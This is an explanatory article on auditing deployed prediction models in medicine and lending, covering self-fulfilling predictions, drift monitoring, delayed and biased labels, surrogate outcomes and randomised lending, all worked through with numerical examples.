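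In an invented example, 60 of 100 patients with slow-growing tumours survive for six months whether or not they have radiotherapy. Of 100 patients with fast-growing tumours, 40 survive with radiotherapy and 20 without it. The old policy gave radiotherapy to the fast-growing group, and the new one withholds it. An auditor would see survival in that group fall from 40% to 20% and the model's AUC rise from 0.60 to 0.71. The AUC rises because 20 more of the patients the model predicted would die have died.

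Retraining can make this worse. Balcarcel and colleagues imagine a hospital that offers ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body, only to patients with at least a 10% predicted chance of survival. The model gives a transplant patient with severe lung failure a 9% chance, so the patient doesn't get ECMO and dies. After retraining on such deaths, the model predicts a 0% chance of survival for similar patients. Unlike a lender that retrains only on the borrowers it accepted, this hospital has every patient's outcome. But its records contain no transplant patients who received ECMO, so the model's predictions for them don't reflect improvements in the treatment.

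### When does a higher AUC mean harm?

Van Amsterdam and colleagues analyse a deliberately simple setting. Each patient has one yes-or-no feature, such as fast or slow tumour growth, and a yes-or-no outcome. Doctors give the treatment to patients whose predicted probability of the outcome is above a threshold. The main theorem makes three assumptions:

1. Before the model, either everyone received the treatment or no one did.
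2. With the model, some patients receive it and others don't.
3. The mix of patients stays the same.

Under these assumptions, van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that some models are both harmful and self-fulfilling. Here, a model is harmful if one group of patients does worse than before, and self-fulfilling if its AUC rises or stays the same.

They also show that a model does harm if it takes the treatment away from a group that benefited or gives it to a group that the treatment hurts. As long as both outcomes occur in each group, the AUC cannot fall if the treatment never makes the predicted outcome less likely, and must fall if the treatment makes it less likely in both groups. In the cancer example, radiotherapy never reduces survival, so the AUC couldn't have fallen. In the hospital example, treatment reduces complications, so the alert's AUC had to fall. Neither result depends on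 how accurate the model was beforehand, so a model that performed very well on historical data can be just as harmful as a poor one.

Because everyone previously had the same treatment, the new policy changes it for only one of the two groups. The other group's outcomes stay where they were. A higher AUC therefore means that the affected group has moved further away from the other one, and a lower AUC means that it has moved closer or changed places with it. Whether that is good news depends on which group it was:

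| Who gets the treatment now | Who got it before | If the AUC rises | If the AUC falls |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Patients with the best outlook | Everyone | Harm | Benefit |
| Patients with the best outlook | No one | Benefit | Harm |
| Patients at the highest risk | Everyone | Benefit | Harm |
| Patients at the highest risk | No one | Harm | Benefit |

The radiotherapy model belongs in the first row and the hospital alert in the last. A rising AUC is a bad sign in half the rows, so an auditor who doesn't know the earlier treatment policy can't interpret the rise.

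Van Amsterdam and colleagues found harmful self-fulfilling models in numerical experiments even with moderate treatment effects, sometimes with an increase in AUC of more than 0.1. The first assumption is more restrictive. Before a hospital adopts a model, its doctors have usually been treating some patients and not others. Van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues (2025), in *The Risks of Risk Assessment*, note that most prediction models come from data that include patients who already received the treatment. Adopting the model may then change treatment in both groups at once, in which case the table no longer applies. Van Amsterdam and colleagues offer the table as a way to look for past harm when a hospital has adopted a model without proper evaluation, and don't recommend it for new models.

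### Why stable calibration is not reassuring

A model is calibrated if its predicted probabilities match the observed rates, so that 40% of the patients with a predicted 40% chance of survival do survive. Checking calibration would have revealed a problem at the cancer centre, because the model predicted that 40% of patients with fast-growing tumours would survive and only 20% did.

But it is strange to want a model to stay calibrated after deployment. In the same simple setting, van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that a model calibrated on historical data stays calibrated after deployment only if, for each group, either the treatment hasn't changed or the treatment doesn't affect the outcome. If the model predicted 40% for a group and was right both before and after deployment, then 40% of that group had the outcome both times, so using the model didn't change the group's outcome rate.

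They conclude that such a model is useless for treatment decisions. That goes slightly too far, since a hospital could use the model to stop giving a burdensome treatment to patients who don't benefit from it. Their survival would stay as predicted, and they would avoid the side effects. In a more realistic model with many features, good calibration could also hide a change in outcomes, because a benefit to some patients might offset harm to others with the same score. Still, a regulator who insists on stable calibration will favour models that leave the predicted outcome unchanged.

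The lender's prediction of 15% can likewise be right every year if the model learned from borrowers who paid the higher rate and similar borrowers still pay it. This accuracy is not evidence that the higher rate is justified. Kehrenberg and colleagues suggest predicting default separately for each interest rate, which would show the lender that these borrowers have a 10% risk at the standard rate. But to estimate that risk, the lender needs records of comparable people who paid the standard rate.

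According to van Amsterdam and colleagues, American and European medicines regulators have planned their monitoring of medical AI mostly around predictive performance. The researchers would rather hospitals tracked changes in treatment decisions and patient outcomes. Comparing outcomes before and after deployment would have revealed the extra deaths at the cancer centre, although other changes in care during the same period could hide such an effect or produce a similar one. The researchers think the best evidence comes from a trial that gives the model to randomly selected caregivers and compares their patients' outcomes with those of the other caregivers' patients.

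### Choosing what to monitor

A hospital may still want to know whether its model's predictions are getting worse. Feng and colleagues, who studied the readmission model, argue that the hospital must first decide which causal quantity to track. Their model predicts each patient's risk of readmission with a follow-up appointment and without one. The positive predictive value (PPV) without an appointment is the share of all patients flagged as high-risk without one who would be readmitted if they didn't get one. Some of these patients did get an appointment, so their outcome without one is a counterfactual.

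They consider three criteria, from the easiest to interpret to the strictest:

1. The average PPV and NPV stay above fixed thresholds.
2. The PPV and NPV stay above thresholds within each of several groups chosen in advance.
3. No group of patients receives over-confident predictions, which means predictions more extreme than the true risk by more than a set tolerance.

With a tolerance of 5 percentage points, the third criterion rejects a prediction of 80% for patients whose true risk is 70%, and a prediction of 20% for patients whose true risk is 30%. It accepts a prediction of 60% for patients whose true risk is 75%, because the error is towards the middle.

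The hospital can check each criterion with two kinds of data. It can use records from ordinary practice, where doctors respond to the predictions as they like, or randomise which patients get an appointment. Three criteria and two data sources make six procedures:

| Criterion | What it requires if treatment is random | What it requires with ordinary records |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average accuracy | Overlap | Overlap, no unobservables, and a preliminary study of how doctors choose treatment |
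| Accuracy within groups | Overlap | The same |
| No over-confident predictions | No further assumption | No unobservables |

The first two criteria use reweighting. If the hospital with the complication alert randomly left 50 of its 200 flagged patients untreated, about 20 of them would have complications. Each of the 50 represents four flagged patients, so the estimate is 80 complications among the 200, or a PPV of 40%. When doctors choose whom to treat, the hospital has to estimate these weights. Overlap is also harder to achieve when the model is good, because doctors who trust it treat almost everyone it flags. The third criterion avoids weights by comparing each patient's outcome with the prediction for the treatment that patient received.

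All six procedures use a cumulative sum chart, a method from factory quality control. Suppose the PPV should be at least 40%. The chart adds 0.4 for each flagged patient who has no complication and subtracts 0.6 for each flagged patient who does. If the PPV is 40%, these amounts cancel out on average. If it falls to 30%, the sum grows by an average of 0.1 per flagged patient. The chart raises an alarm when the total since any earlier date passes a limit.

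Feng and colleagues tested the procedures on simulated patients, with a sudden change in risk after the 500th patient. They used 12 settings, which varied the size of the change, whether it affected everyone or only one group, and whether it affected patients' risk with an appointment or their risk without one. Each procedure had at most a 10% chance of a false alarm over 4,000 patients.

The third criterion consistently detected the change fastest, especially when the change was small or affected few patients. Randomising treatment sped up detection when the change affected patients with an appointment, but slowed it when the change affected those without one. This makes sense because doctors in the simulation gave fewer appointments than the randomised design did, so their ordinary records contained more patients without one. For the third criterion, the two data sources performed almost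 equally well.

The simulations also included a naive monitor that ignored the effect of treatment. It raised an alarm sooner than any other monitor when risk changed for every patient, but was among the slowest in some other settings. Its speed overstates how well it detects such a change, because the measured PPV had already fallen when doctors started acting on the predictions, which moved the monitor closer to an alarm before anything went wrong.

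Feng and colleagues consider the third criterion with ordinary records a reasonable choice for this model. It needs neither randomisation nor a preliminary study, and it was nearly as fast as the fastest alternative. But it assumes there are no unobservables, and an alarm may only mean that the model was slightly miscalibrated from the start. Ansari and colleagues add that this kind of procedure detects a change but doesn't measure its size.

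Auditors can also monitor only the patients who don't get the extra treatment, since the prediction can't have changed their outcomes by leading to that treatment. Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2022), in *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms*, show that this can work even when doctors use information missing from the records, provided that the resulting bias stays constant. Suppose doctors don't give the extra treatment to patients who look well, so untreated patients with a predicted risk of 40% have complications only 30% of the time. If that rate later rises to 45%, the monitor can still detect the 15-point increase in risk.

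However, the bias may change over time. As doctors come to trust a model, they may stop making exceptions for patients who look well. They also leave fewer high-risk patients untreated, so there is less data for monitoring where it is most needed. Simulations in the 2022 paper showed that too much trust in a model can delay the discovery that it has deteriorated.

Perfect monitoring of a model's predictions wouldn't show whether the model helps anyone. The radiotherapy model predicts survival *with* treatment, and 40% of patients with fast-growing tumours would still survive if they received it. The prediction is still accurate, and the harm comes from how the centre uses it. Feng and colleagues treat a model's effect on patients as a separate quantity, which needs a different kind of randomised study to measure.

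### Separating the prediction from the result

Some models predict things that no decision can change. A patient either has pneumonia or doesn't when the X-ray is taken, whatever the software predicts, but the prediction may affect whether the patient survives. An auditor can therefore judge the model's accuracy by the confirmed diagnosis and its usefulness by survival.

*Bounding the Causal Impact of ML-assisted Decision-Making via Counterfactual Correctness* (Zhang, Skalnes and colleagues, 2026) uses this separation to estimate the effect of an updated model without a new trial, since hospitals can rarely run one for every update. Suppose doctors used the old model for 1,000 patients in an earlier trial. The new model would have made the same prediction for 900 of them, of whom 810 survived. The old model was wrong about the other 100, of whom 70 survived, and the new one would have been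 right. If doctors respond the same way to the same prediction, between 810 and 910 of the 1,000 would have survived with the new model. If, in addition, a correct prediction never leads to a worse result than a wrong one, the lower limit rises to 880.

The assumption that doctors respond in the same way is doubtful, because they may follow a model more readily if they know it is more accurate. Zhang and colleagues therefore allow outcomes to depend on trust, and assume that more trust improves outcomes when the prediction is right and worsens them when it is wrong. Trial data can contradict these assumptions but can't prove them. The method also requires that predictions don't affect the label itself, so it is unsuitable for loan defaults or hospital readmissions.

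### Testing for performativity with random predictions

Comparing flagged and unflagged cases doesn't show an organisation whether its predictions affect outcomes, because the groups differ before anybody acts. In the hospital example, the untreated risk was 40% for flagged patients and 5% for unflagged patients.

Gower-Winter and Krempl (2026), in *Actions Have Consequences*, propose assigning the predictions at random. For each case, a coin toss decides whether the people making decisions receive a prediction of "high risk" or "low risk", and they act on it as they normally would. The two groups are alike on average, so a significant difference in their outcomes shows that the predictions had an effect. The organisation can run this test while it is still collecting data, before it has built a model. (Whether it would be right to do so is another matter.)

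The number of cases needed in each group, according to Gower-Winter and Krempl, is

N = 3.841 × (2s − s²) / (2d²)

where s is the sum of the two outcome rates and d is the difference between them. The number 3.841 is the value that the test statistic (chi-squared) must exceed for significance at the usual 5% level.

The lender could use this test to find out whether a "high risk" label, and the higher interest rate that follows, raises defaults from 10% to 15% among the borrowers who now pay that rate. The sum of the rates is 0.25 and the difference is 0.05, so

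N = 3.841 × (0.50 − 0.0625) / 0.005 = 336

A test with 336 borrowers in each group would miss the effect about half the time, though Gower-Winter and Krempl present this as the minimum number needed to detect it reliably. The formula gives the sample size at which an average result just reaches the threshold for significance. At that size, a measured difference of 5 percentage points is just large enough to be significant. The true difference is also 5 points, and chance makes the measured difference smaller about as often as larger.

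A test's probability of detecting a real effect is called its power, and researchers commonly aim for 80%. The guide *Statistical primer* (2018) gives a standard formula that takes power into account:

N = (1.96 × √(2p(1 − p)) + 0.842 × √(a(1 − a) + b(1 − b)))² / (a − b)²

In this formula, a and b are the two outcome rates and p is their average. 1.96 is the square root of 3.841, and 0.842 corresponds to 80% power. For rates of 10% and 15%, the formula gives 686 cases per group, about twice the earlier 336. Replacing 0.842 with zero, the value for 50% power, gives 336 again, so Gower-Winter and Krempl's formula is the same calculation with only an even chance of detecting the difference.

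In total, the lender would need 1,372 borrowers of this type. They make up 100 of every 1,000 applicants, so the test would require nearly 14,000 applications. Smaller effects require much larger samples. If the higher rate raised defaults only from 5% to 6%, the test would need about 8,200 borrowers in each group for 80% power. Gower-Winter and Krempl use the term "regions of indistinguishability" for combinations of outcome rates that a test can't tell apart with the cases available. In their simulations, these regions shrink as the sample grows, as expected, but their formula understates the regions' size for anyone who wants reliable detection.

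Gower-Winter and Krempl knew of no dataset collected to study outcome performativity, so they used real records from ZOZOTOWN, a Japanese fashion website. The site had randomly chosen where on the page to show each recommended item. They treated the position (left or right) as the "prediction" and a click as the outcome. They found a significant effect in the data for men's fashion but not in the data for women's. The effect was tiny, and they detected it in only 52% of samples of 100,000 recommendations from the men's data. The example shows how much data it can take to detect a small effect. It reveals little about how common outcome performativity is, because a position on a web page isn't a prediction about a customer.

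The test can also miss large effects that cancel out. Suppose a "high risk" label lowers the rate of a bad outcome from 10% to 5% for half the cases, because they receive useful help, and raises it from 10% to 15% for the other half. The average is 10% with or without the label, so no sample size would reveal a difference. Gower-Winter and Krempl acknowledge that when effects vary like this, their test can show that performativity is present but not that it is absent. They also leave out how long outcomes take to arrive. If the lender judges loans after 24 months, it would have to wait two years after the last loan in the test for the full result. Until then, it would keep setting interest rates with a model whose effect on defaults it doesn't know.

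## What can an audit say before the outcomes arrive, or if they never do?

A lender that judges its loans after 24 months will want some idea of how they are doing before then. Six months after our lender approved its 600 applications, 9 borrowers have defaulted, or 1.5%. Another 21 will default later, bringing the rate to 5%.

The early figure understates the default rate because it counts every open loan as a good one. Leaving out the open loans overstates the rate, since a default can happen at any time but most borrowers finish repaying only at the end of the loan. If 51 borrowers had paid off their loans by month six, 9 of the 60 closed loans would be defaults, or 15%.

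Label delay also makes a growing lender look safer. Suppose the lender makes another 1,200 loans of the same quality after the first 600 have reached the end of their terms. Six months later, 18 of the new loans and 30 of the old ones have defaulted. The default rate across all 1,800 loans is 2.7%, although the lender's decisions are no better.

### Projecting from early defaults

If 30% of defaults normally show up within six months, the lender can divide 9 by 0.3 and project 30 defaults, or 5%. This is reweighting again, with each early default standing for 3.33 eventual ones. The 30% comes from older loans, so the projection is only right if defaults still follow the same timetable:

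| What happens to the new loans | Defaults by month six | Projected total | Actual total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing changes | 9 | 30 (5%) | 30 (5%) |
| Defaults come sooner (50% by month six) | 15 | 50 (8.3%) | 30 (5%) |
| Defaults come later (20% by month six) | 6 | 20 (3.3%) | 30 (5%) |
| Twice as many defaults, but later (15% by month six) | 9 | 30 (5%) | 60 (10%) |

The last row is the most dangerous case because the six-month figure looks normal. A lender's payment holidays during a recession could produce this pattern, since they postpone defaults without preventing them.

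An auditor who isn't sure how quickly defaults appear can report a range. If between 15% and 50% of defaults show up by month six, 9 early defaults imply a total of 18 to 60. Chance adds more uncertainty because 9 is a small number. Even if exactly 30% of defaults show up by then, the 95% confidence interval for the total runs from about 14 to 57.

Another weakness is that the cases resolved first may not be typical, as Solozobov (2026) points out in *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth*. In card fraud, for example, customers report some frauds within days and never notice others. A system that catches obvious fraud but misses subtle fraud would look better in the early data than it is.

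### How long should an auditor wait?

The simplest remedy is to wait a fixed period after each decision before including it in the audit. According to Solozobov, payment companies commonly wait 120 days or more before they evaluate a fraud model. Waiting makes the figures more complete, but they describe older decisions.

If the auditor has a deadline, waiting also reduces the number of usable cases. Gaikwad (2026), in *Delay Complexity Dimension*, models this trade-off for someone training a classifier. An outcome read after a wait of W is wrong with probability

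ν₀ × exp(−βW)

where ν₀ is the error rate with no waiting and β is how quickly the errors disappear. If the total time available is T, the share of cases old enough to use is 1 − W/T. In a simulation, the classifier made 6.8 percentage points more mistakes than the best possible rule when it used immediate outcomes. The excess fell almost to zero with a moderate wait, then rose again as the usable cases ran out.

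Gaikwad also used real records of about 16 million clicks on online advertisements, which show whether each click led to a "conversion", such as a purchase, within 30 days. Because every outcome is known, the effect of a shorter wait can be measured. With short windows, a classifier trained only on the conversions recorded so far had an AUC about 0.02 lower than one trained on the final outcomes. The gap closed by 30 days, and reweighting the early outcomes closed part of it sooner. After only 12 hours, knowing whether a conversion had arrived removed about 45% of the uncertainty about whether one ever would.

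These results are more encouraging for training a model than for auditing one. If half the conversions arrive late for every type of customer, the ranking, and so the AUC, can stay the same even though the count of conversions is half what it should be. Similarly, a lender could learn from six-month defaults which borrowers are riskiest and still badly underestimate how many will default.

### Filling in the open cases

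An auditor can also estimate the risk of each open case separately. Of our 591 borrowers who haven't defaulted by month six, 21 eventually will, so their average risk is 3.6%, down from 5% at the start. In another of Gaikwad's simulations, classifiers that discarded open cases or treated them as negative had error rates about 2.5 percentage points above the best rule's, even after 6,400 examples. Filling in the open cases with probabilities nearly eliminated this excess error, but this method used the true pattern of delays, which an auditor would have to estimate.

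*A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (Prati and de Faria, 2026) applies a similar idea to continuous monitoring. The method first adds each new case to the running totals as the model's predicted probability of a bad outcome, recalibrated on the outcomes already known. It replaces that probability with the real outcome when it arrives. The estimate is right on average if the probabilities are accurate and the outcomes still to come are missing at random, given the model's score and prediction.

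That last condition often fails. Prati and de Faria set the probability when the case arrives and don't update it. For our lender, each of the 591 open loans would still count as 0.05 of a default at month six, so the estimated total would be 39 defaults instead of 30.

The correction had uneven results in their tests. One test used 284,807 card transactions, of which 0.17% were fraudulent. The researchers simulated a system that receives the outcome of every transaction it approves but of only 10% of those it flags, so the data had selective labels as well as delays. They measured recall (sensitivity), precision (PPV) and F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines the two.

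Using only confirmed outcomes understated recall by about 42 percentage points, because the records included every fraud the system missed but few of those it caught. The correction reduced the error to 1 point when outcomes arrived immediately, but only to 14 points when they were delayed. With delays, it also underestimated F1 by about two thirds. On a second dataset, of computer network connections, the correction estimated recall almost exactly but underestimated precision by about 9 points and specificity by about 7.

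The correction can also increase the error. In a simulation where every outcome eventually arrived, but bad outcomes took about 12 times as long as good ones, recall among confirmed cases was off by 0.3 points on average over 200 runs. The corrected figure was 5.5 points too high. The method doesn't account for the fact that, in this simulation, a case that is still open is more likely to be bad than its original score suggests.

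Prati and de Faria also report a single run with similar delays in which recall was 0.859 among confirmed cases and true recall was 0.711. They attribute the gap to a surplus of good outcomes among the early ones, but recall is calculated only from bad cases, so that surplus can't change it. Given the 200-run result, at least part of the gap was probably due to chance.

### Watching the inputs

Applications arrive long before defaults do, so many lenders watch for changes in the people who apply or borrow. A common measure is the population stability index (PSI), which compares the share of cases in each category now, a, with the share in an earlier period, b:

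PSI = the sum of (a − b) × ln(a / b) over all categories

Solozobov describes a PSI of 0.2 as the usual threshold for a significant change. Our lender's borrowers are 75% high-income and 25% low-income. If the split becomes 50–50, the PSI is 0.27, which is above the threshold. This warning is useful because, with default rates of 2% for high-income borrowers and 14% for low-income borrowers, the overall rate will rise from 5% to 8%. But if a recession doubles the default rate in each group and the income split stays the same, the PSI is zero while the overall default rate rises to 10%.

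Solozobov tested both kinds of change on 590,540 online transactions covering six months. The first month was used for the reference data and to build a simple fraud model, and the other five were used for testing. The monitor combined measures of the inputs, the model's scores and its uncertainty. When Solozobov added random noise to three of the inputs, the monitor detected the change in all five months. It detected nothing in any month when Solozobov relabelled a growing share of frauds as legitimate and left the inputs alone, because the relabelling didn't affect anything it measured.

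The five successes are less impressive than they look. In the first test month, the model's F1 was 0.179 with the added noise and 0.178 without it, so the monitor raised an alarm about a harmless change. By the last month, the noise had lowered F1 only from 0.142 to 0.123, while the relabelling, which the monitor did not detect, had lowered it to 0.008. Relabelling is an odd way to imitate fraudsters who learn to evade a model, because it makes fraud rarer instead of harder to spot. Solozobov lists seven kinds of substitute for missing outcomes, including complaint rates and disagreement between models, but tested only three.

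The same paper gives the available evidence a "sufficiency" score, which falls as the latest confirmed outcomes get older. In a simulation with no drift, the score dropped from 0.51 after 30 days to 0.04 after 180. That decline mostly reflects the weights and decay rate Solozobov chose, so the score represents a policy on stale evidence, not a measurement of how fast evidence goes stale.

*Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (Lafrance, Khoury and Tremblay, 2026) compares input monitors with one that needs outcomes. The model being monitored uses a survey of technology workers to predict who has sought treatment for a mental health condition. It relies heavily on whether respondents report that their condition interferes with their work. The simulation gradually weakens the link between this answer and seeking treatment, and the model's precision falls from 0.78 to 0.69.

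None of the input monitors gave a reliable warning. One tracked the largest change among 22 inputs and raised an alarm at 14 of the 21 points checked, although the process generating the inputs never changed. A detector that used actual outcomes was set to raise an alarm when precision fell by more than 5 percentage points. It did so at step 6 when outcomes arrived immediately, at step 10 when they took a week, and never when they took a month or a year.

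The simulation was too short for the detector to register the drop. Each step represents about 1.7 days, so the whole simulation lasts about 33 days. A month's delay is 18 steps, so the drop at step 6 would have reached the detector at step 24, about a week after the simulation ended. The experiment therefore shows only that the system would have kept making predictions with the faulty model during the delay, not that slow outcomes are useless for detecting a problem.

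### Estimating accuracy from the model's own confidence

If a model's probabilities are well calibrated, an auditor can use them to estimate its accuracy without any outcomes:

estimated accuracy = (1/n) × the sum of the model's probability that each decision is right

Suppose the lender's model predicts a 2% risk for high-income borrowers and 14% for low-income ones. Then 441 of the 450 high-income approvals and 129 of the 150 low-income approvals should be good, which makes 570 of 600, or 95%. This estimate is correct. The same method can estimate other measures, such as recall. If the lender puts all 150 low-income borrowers on a watch list, it should expect the list to contain 21 of the 30 expected defaulters, a recall of 70%.

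This method, which practitioners call confidence-based performance estimation, handles a change in the mix of borrowers well. It fails when the same kinds of borrowers become riskier, because the model keeps giving them the old probabilities. Solozobov calls this circular because the estimate relies on calibration, which fails when the link between inputs and outcomes changes, and the auditor needs recent outcomes to detect that failure.

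The methods described so far give quite different answers for our lender:

| What changes | True default rate | Projection from early defaults | Input monitor | Estimate from the model's confidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Half the borrowers have low incomes | 8% | 8% | Alarm | 8% |
| Risk doubles in both income bands | 10% | 10% | No alarm | 5% |
| Risk doubles, and defaults come later | 10% | 5% | No alarm | 5% |

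A model's confidence may be wrong even when the world hasn't changed. Prati and de Faria tested a model that predicts whether flights will be delayed. Its average confidence was 73%, but only 64% of its predictions were right. Recalibrating it on flights that had already landed reduced the gap to about one percentage point. In the card-fraud data, all the missing outcomes belonged to transactions the model had flagged. Using its raw scores in place of those outcomes meant that the scores determined whether its flags counted as correct, and gave an F1 of 0.95 when the true value was 0.012. Recalibration brought the estimate down to 0.011.

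Recalibration worked well for flights because the outcomes arrived within hours. A lender would have to recalibrate on loans made two years earlier. If a monitoring period is shorter than the delay before outcomes arrive, none of its cases has an outcome by the time it ends. Prati and de Faria observe that the estimate then consists entirely of the model's own calibrated probabilities.

### Do several models disagree?

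Models that fit the same historical data equally well tend to agree on familiar cases and disagree on unfamiliar ones, so growing disagreement may be a sign of trouble. Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025) turn this into a test in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*. They train a neural network whose last layer describes a range of plausible models. They draw many models from that range, record how often each one disagrees with the main model on a batch of ordinary cases, and keep the highest rate. They repeat this on many batches to learn how much disagreement is normal. The test raises an alarm if the highest rate on a new batch is above the rates from 90% of the ordinary batches.

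The researchers tried it on data where the main model was known to perform worse. For microscope images of lymph nodes from a different hospital, the test detected the problem 89% of the time with 10 images and 99% with 50. It was much less dependable on heart disease records, with detection rates of 38%, 25% and 69% for batches of 10, 20 and 50 patients, and those rates varied widely between runs.

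The monitor was better at avoiding false alarms. Nguyen and colleagues trained a model on hospital records from before 2018 to predict deaths within 14 days. The model's performance barely changed on later patients, and the monitor raised few false alarms. When they instead trained the model on patients aged 18 to 52 and applied it to a wider range of ages, its performance fell and the monitor detected the drop.

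Disagreement between fixed models can't detect a change in the link between inputs and outcomes, although Solozobov rates it as moderately able to. If the inputs stay the same, the models give the same answers and disagree as often as before. If a recession makes familiar kinds of borrowers riskier, a second model can help detect it only after the lender retrains that model on recent defaults, so the lender still has to wait for some outcomes.

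Disagreement between plausible models may be more useful for choosing which outcomes to pursue. A lender could pay for credit reports on a few borrowers instead of waiting for every borrower's outcome. In Gaikwad's simulations, a fixed budget was best spent on cases where plausible models disagreed and the outcome was likely to arrive late. This beat random selection at every budget tested.

Much of the evidence for all these methods comes from simulated delays or artificial changes to old data, a common weakness in work on monitoring. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde, 2026) reviews 44 studies of ways to monitor, audit and govern machine learning systems in use. Many proposed a design or prototype, but fewer tested one in a realistic working environment or over a long period.

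### When the recorded outcome is the wrong one

Waiting doesn't help if the records contain only a proxy for the outcome, such as arrests instead of crimes or medical costs instead of medical need. *Label bias* occurs when the proxy differs systematically from the true outcome. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2024) shows that label bias can make a worse model look better.

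Suppose two neighbourhoods each have 1,000 residents, of whom 400 commit an offence in the first year. People who offended have a 50% chance of offending in the second year, and everyone else has a 20% chance. The neighbourhoods differ only in policing. Police arrest 60% of offenders in one and 20% in the other. Now consider the residents with no arrest in the first year:

| | Heavily policed | Lightly policed |
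| --- | --- | --- |
| No arrest in the first year | 760 | 920 |
| Of these, offend in the second year | 200 (26%) | 280 (30%) |
| Of these, arrested in the second year | 120 (16%) | 56 (6%) |

A clean record is better evidence of good behaviour where the police catch most offenders. People with clean records in a heavily policed area are therefore less likely to offend than people with clean records elsewhere, but more likely to be arrested. A model that predicts arrests will give them higher risk scores because of where they live. If an auditor checks the model against arrests, including the neighbourhood will appear to improve its accuracy, even though it raises the scores of people who are less likely to offend.

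Zanger-Tishler and colleagues derive from this the rule that a developer should leave out a feature if, among people who are alike in the other features, it is linked to the proxy and the true outcome in opposite directions. The problem comes from systematic error in the proxy. If arrests differed from offences only by random noise, unrelated to where people live, adding the neighbourhood would generally do no harm.

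They tried the rule on 25,918 felony arrests from an American county, but had to simulate the offending because nobody had recorded it. The results show what would follow under various assumptions about crime, but cannot establish which assumption is true. A second test used a privacy-protected version of the data behind the healthcare algorithm that underestimated Black patients' needs. The researchers trained two models to predict patients' future costs, one on 150 features, including past costs and demographic details, and the other on only the 128 that described current health. For every size of care programme, the smaller model selected more patients who went on to have at least three chronic diseases, and more Black patients.

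Extra features usually help a model predict the outcome it was trained on, so the larger model would tend to do better in an audit against costs. The researchers could not have seen that it was worse if the data hadn't also contained a more direct measure of health. They suggest that developers who can't afford to collect the true outcome for everyone should try to collect it for a smaller group, and use that group to check which features help.

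### What would make a surrogate trustworthy?

Medicine has long used *surrogate outcomes*, such as blood pressure in place of strokes or tumour size in place of survival. A good surrogate shortens a trial by years, but a measure that predicts the outcome well can still be a bad guide to whether a treatment works. Heart attack survivors with more irregular heartbeats were more likely to die, so doctors in the 1980s prescribed drugs that suppressed the irregular beats. In the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, patients given either of two such drugs died at more than twice the rate of those given a placebo.

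The same thing could happen to our lender. Suppose 60 of the 600 borrowers miss a payment in the first three months, and 24 of them go on to default. Only 6 of the other 540 default, so an early missed payment predicts default very well. The lender then starts sending text reminders, and early missed payments fall from 60 to 30. An auditor who applied each group's old default rate would now project about 18 defaults. But the reminders helped only borrowers who had forgotten to pay. The 24 in financial difficulty still miss payments and still default, so the total stays at 30.

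A strict test of a surrogate, the Prentice criterion, would detect this. It requires that among people with the same surrogate result, the true outcome doesn't depend on their treatment. Among borrowers who missed an early payment, 40% defaulted without the reminders and 80% defaulted with them, so the surrogate fails. Checking this requires true outcomes for at least some past cases under both policies. Medical researchers also compare many completed trials to see whether treatments that improved the surrogate more also improved the true outcome more. Even a surrogate that passes may fail for a new kind of treatment, or a new model, that works differently.

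An auditor of software that reads medical images needs to know which patients had the disease, but having specialists reread thousands of scans is expensive. A cheaper method is to have a language model read the radiologists' original reports and extract a label, such as "pneumonia" or "no pneumonia". Each label then depends on whether the radiologist interpreted the scan correctly and mentioned the finding, and on how the language model interprets phrases such as "cannot exclude early pneumonia".

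Suppose 100 patients have pneumonia, the radiologists report it in 80 of them, and the language model extracts the diagnosis correctly from every report. If the image-reading software detects 15 of the 20 cases that the radiologists missed, the audit will count all 15 as false alarms. The software would look more accurate if it made the same mistakes as the radiologists. It might well make them if its developers trained it on similar reports, or if the radiologists saw its findings before writing theirs.

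Asking doctors to check the extracted labels against the reports would test only whether the language model read the reports correctly. To validate the labels as a measure of disease, the auditor needs a sample of patients with independent evidence, such as a CT scan, a laboratory test or a later diagnosis. That sample has to include patients whose reports mention nothing wrong, because rechecking only the positive cases can't reveal the missed ones. If the software is meant to help patients live longer, even a correct diagnosis is still a surrogate, since finding more disease doesn't always lead to treatment that helps.

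## What does deliberate randomisation buy, and what does it cost?

The lender's most direct way to learn about the applicants it refuses is to lend to some of them. Suppose it picks 40 of the 400 refused applications at random and grants them, and 10 of the 40 borrowers default. Chance alone decided who got these loans, so the 40 are a fair sample of the 400, and the estimated default rate among refused applicants is 25%.

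With such a small sample, the estimate is imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for a rate p measured on n random cases is approximately

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

In this example, the range is 25% plus or minus 13.4 percentage points, or roughly 12% to 38%. That means 46 to 154 defaults among the 400. Adding the 30 defaults the lender already observed gives a default rate of about 8% to 18% for all 1,000 applicants. Between 62% and 72% of the lender's original decisions were right.

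Without the lottery, the default rate could have been anywhere from 3% to 43%. The forty loans made by lottery narrowed that range by almost three quarters, with no assumption about what the officers noticed. However, the old range was certain to contain the true rate, while the new one is a confidence interval, and about one in 20 such intervals misses the true rate.

Forty loans are also too few to rule out the overall default rate of 8% that imputation gave by assuming refused applicants were no riskier than approved ones with the same income. The true rate is 13%, but the lottery's interval starts at 7.6%, just low enough to include 8%.

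### The price of a better estimate

Suppose each default costs the lender 5,000 and each repaid loan earns it 1,000. The 40 loans lose 50,000 on the defaulters and earn 30,000 from the others, so the lottery costs 20,000, or 500 per loan. If similar applications keep arriving and the true rate among refused applicants is 25%, larger lotteries would typically give these results:

| Random loans | Default rate, refused applicants | Default rate, all applicants | Expected cost |
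| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 40 | 12% to 38% | 8% to 18% | 20,000 |
| 160 | 18% to 32% | 10% to 16% | 80,000 |
| 640 | 22% to 28% | 12% to 14% | 320,000 |

Halving the interval takes four times as many loans and four times as much money. Monedo, the company whose data Kozodoi and colleagues used, approved 1,967 loans at random, enough for a margin of error of about two percentage points.

How precise the estimate needs to be depends on the decision. One default cancels the profit on five repaid loans, so the lender breaks even when one borrower in six (16.7%) defaults. That rate lies inside the first interval but outside the second, so the lender would need more than 40 loans to be confident that refusing these applicants saves money.

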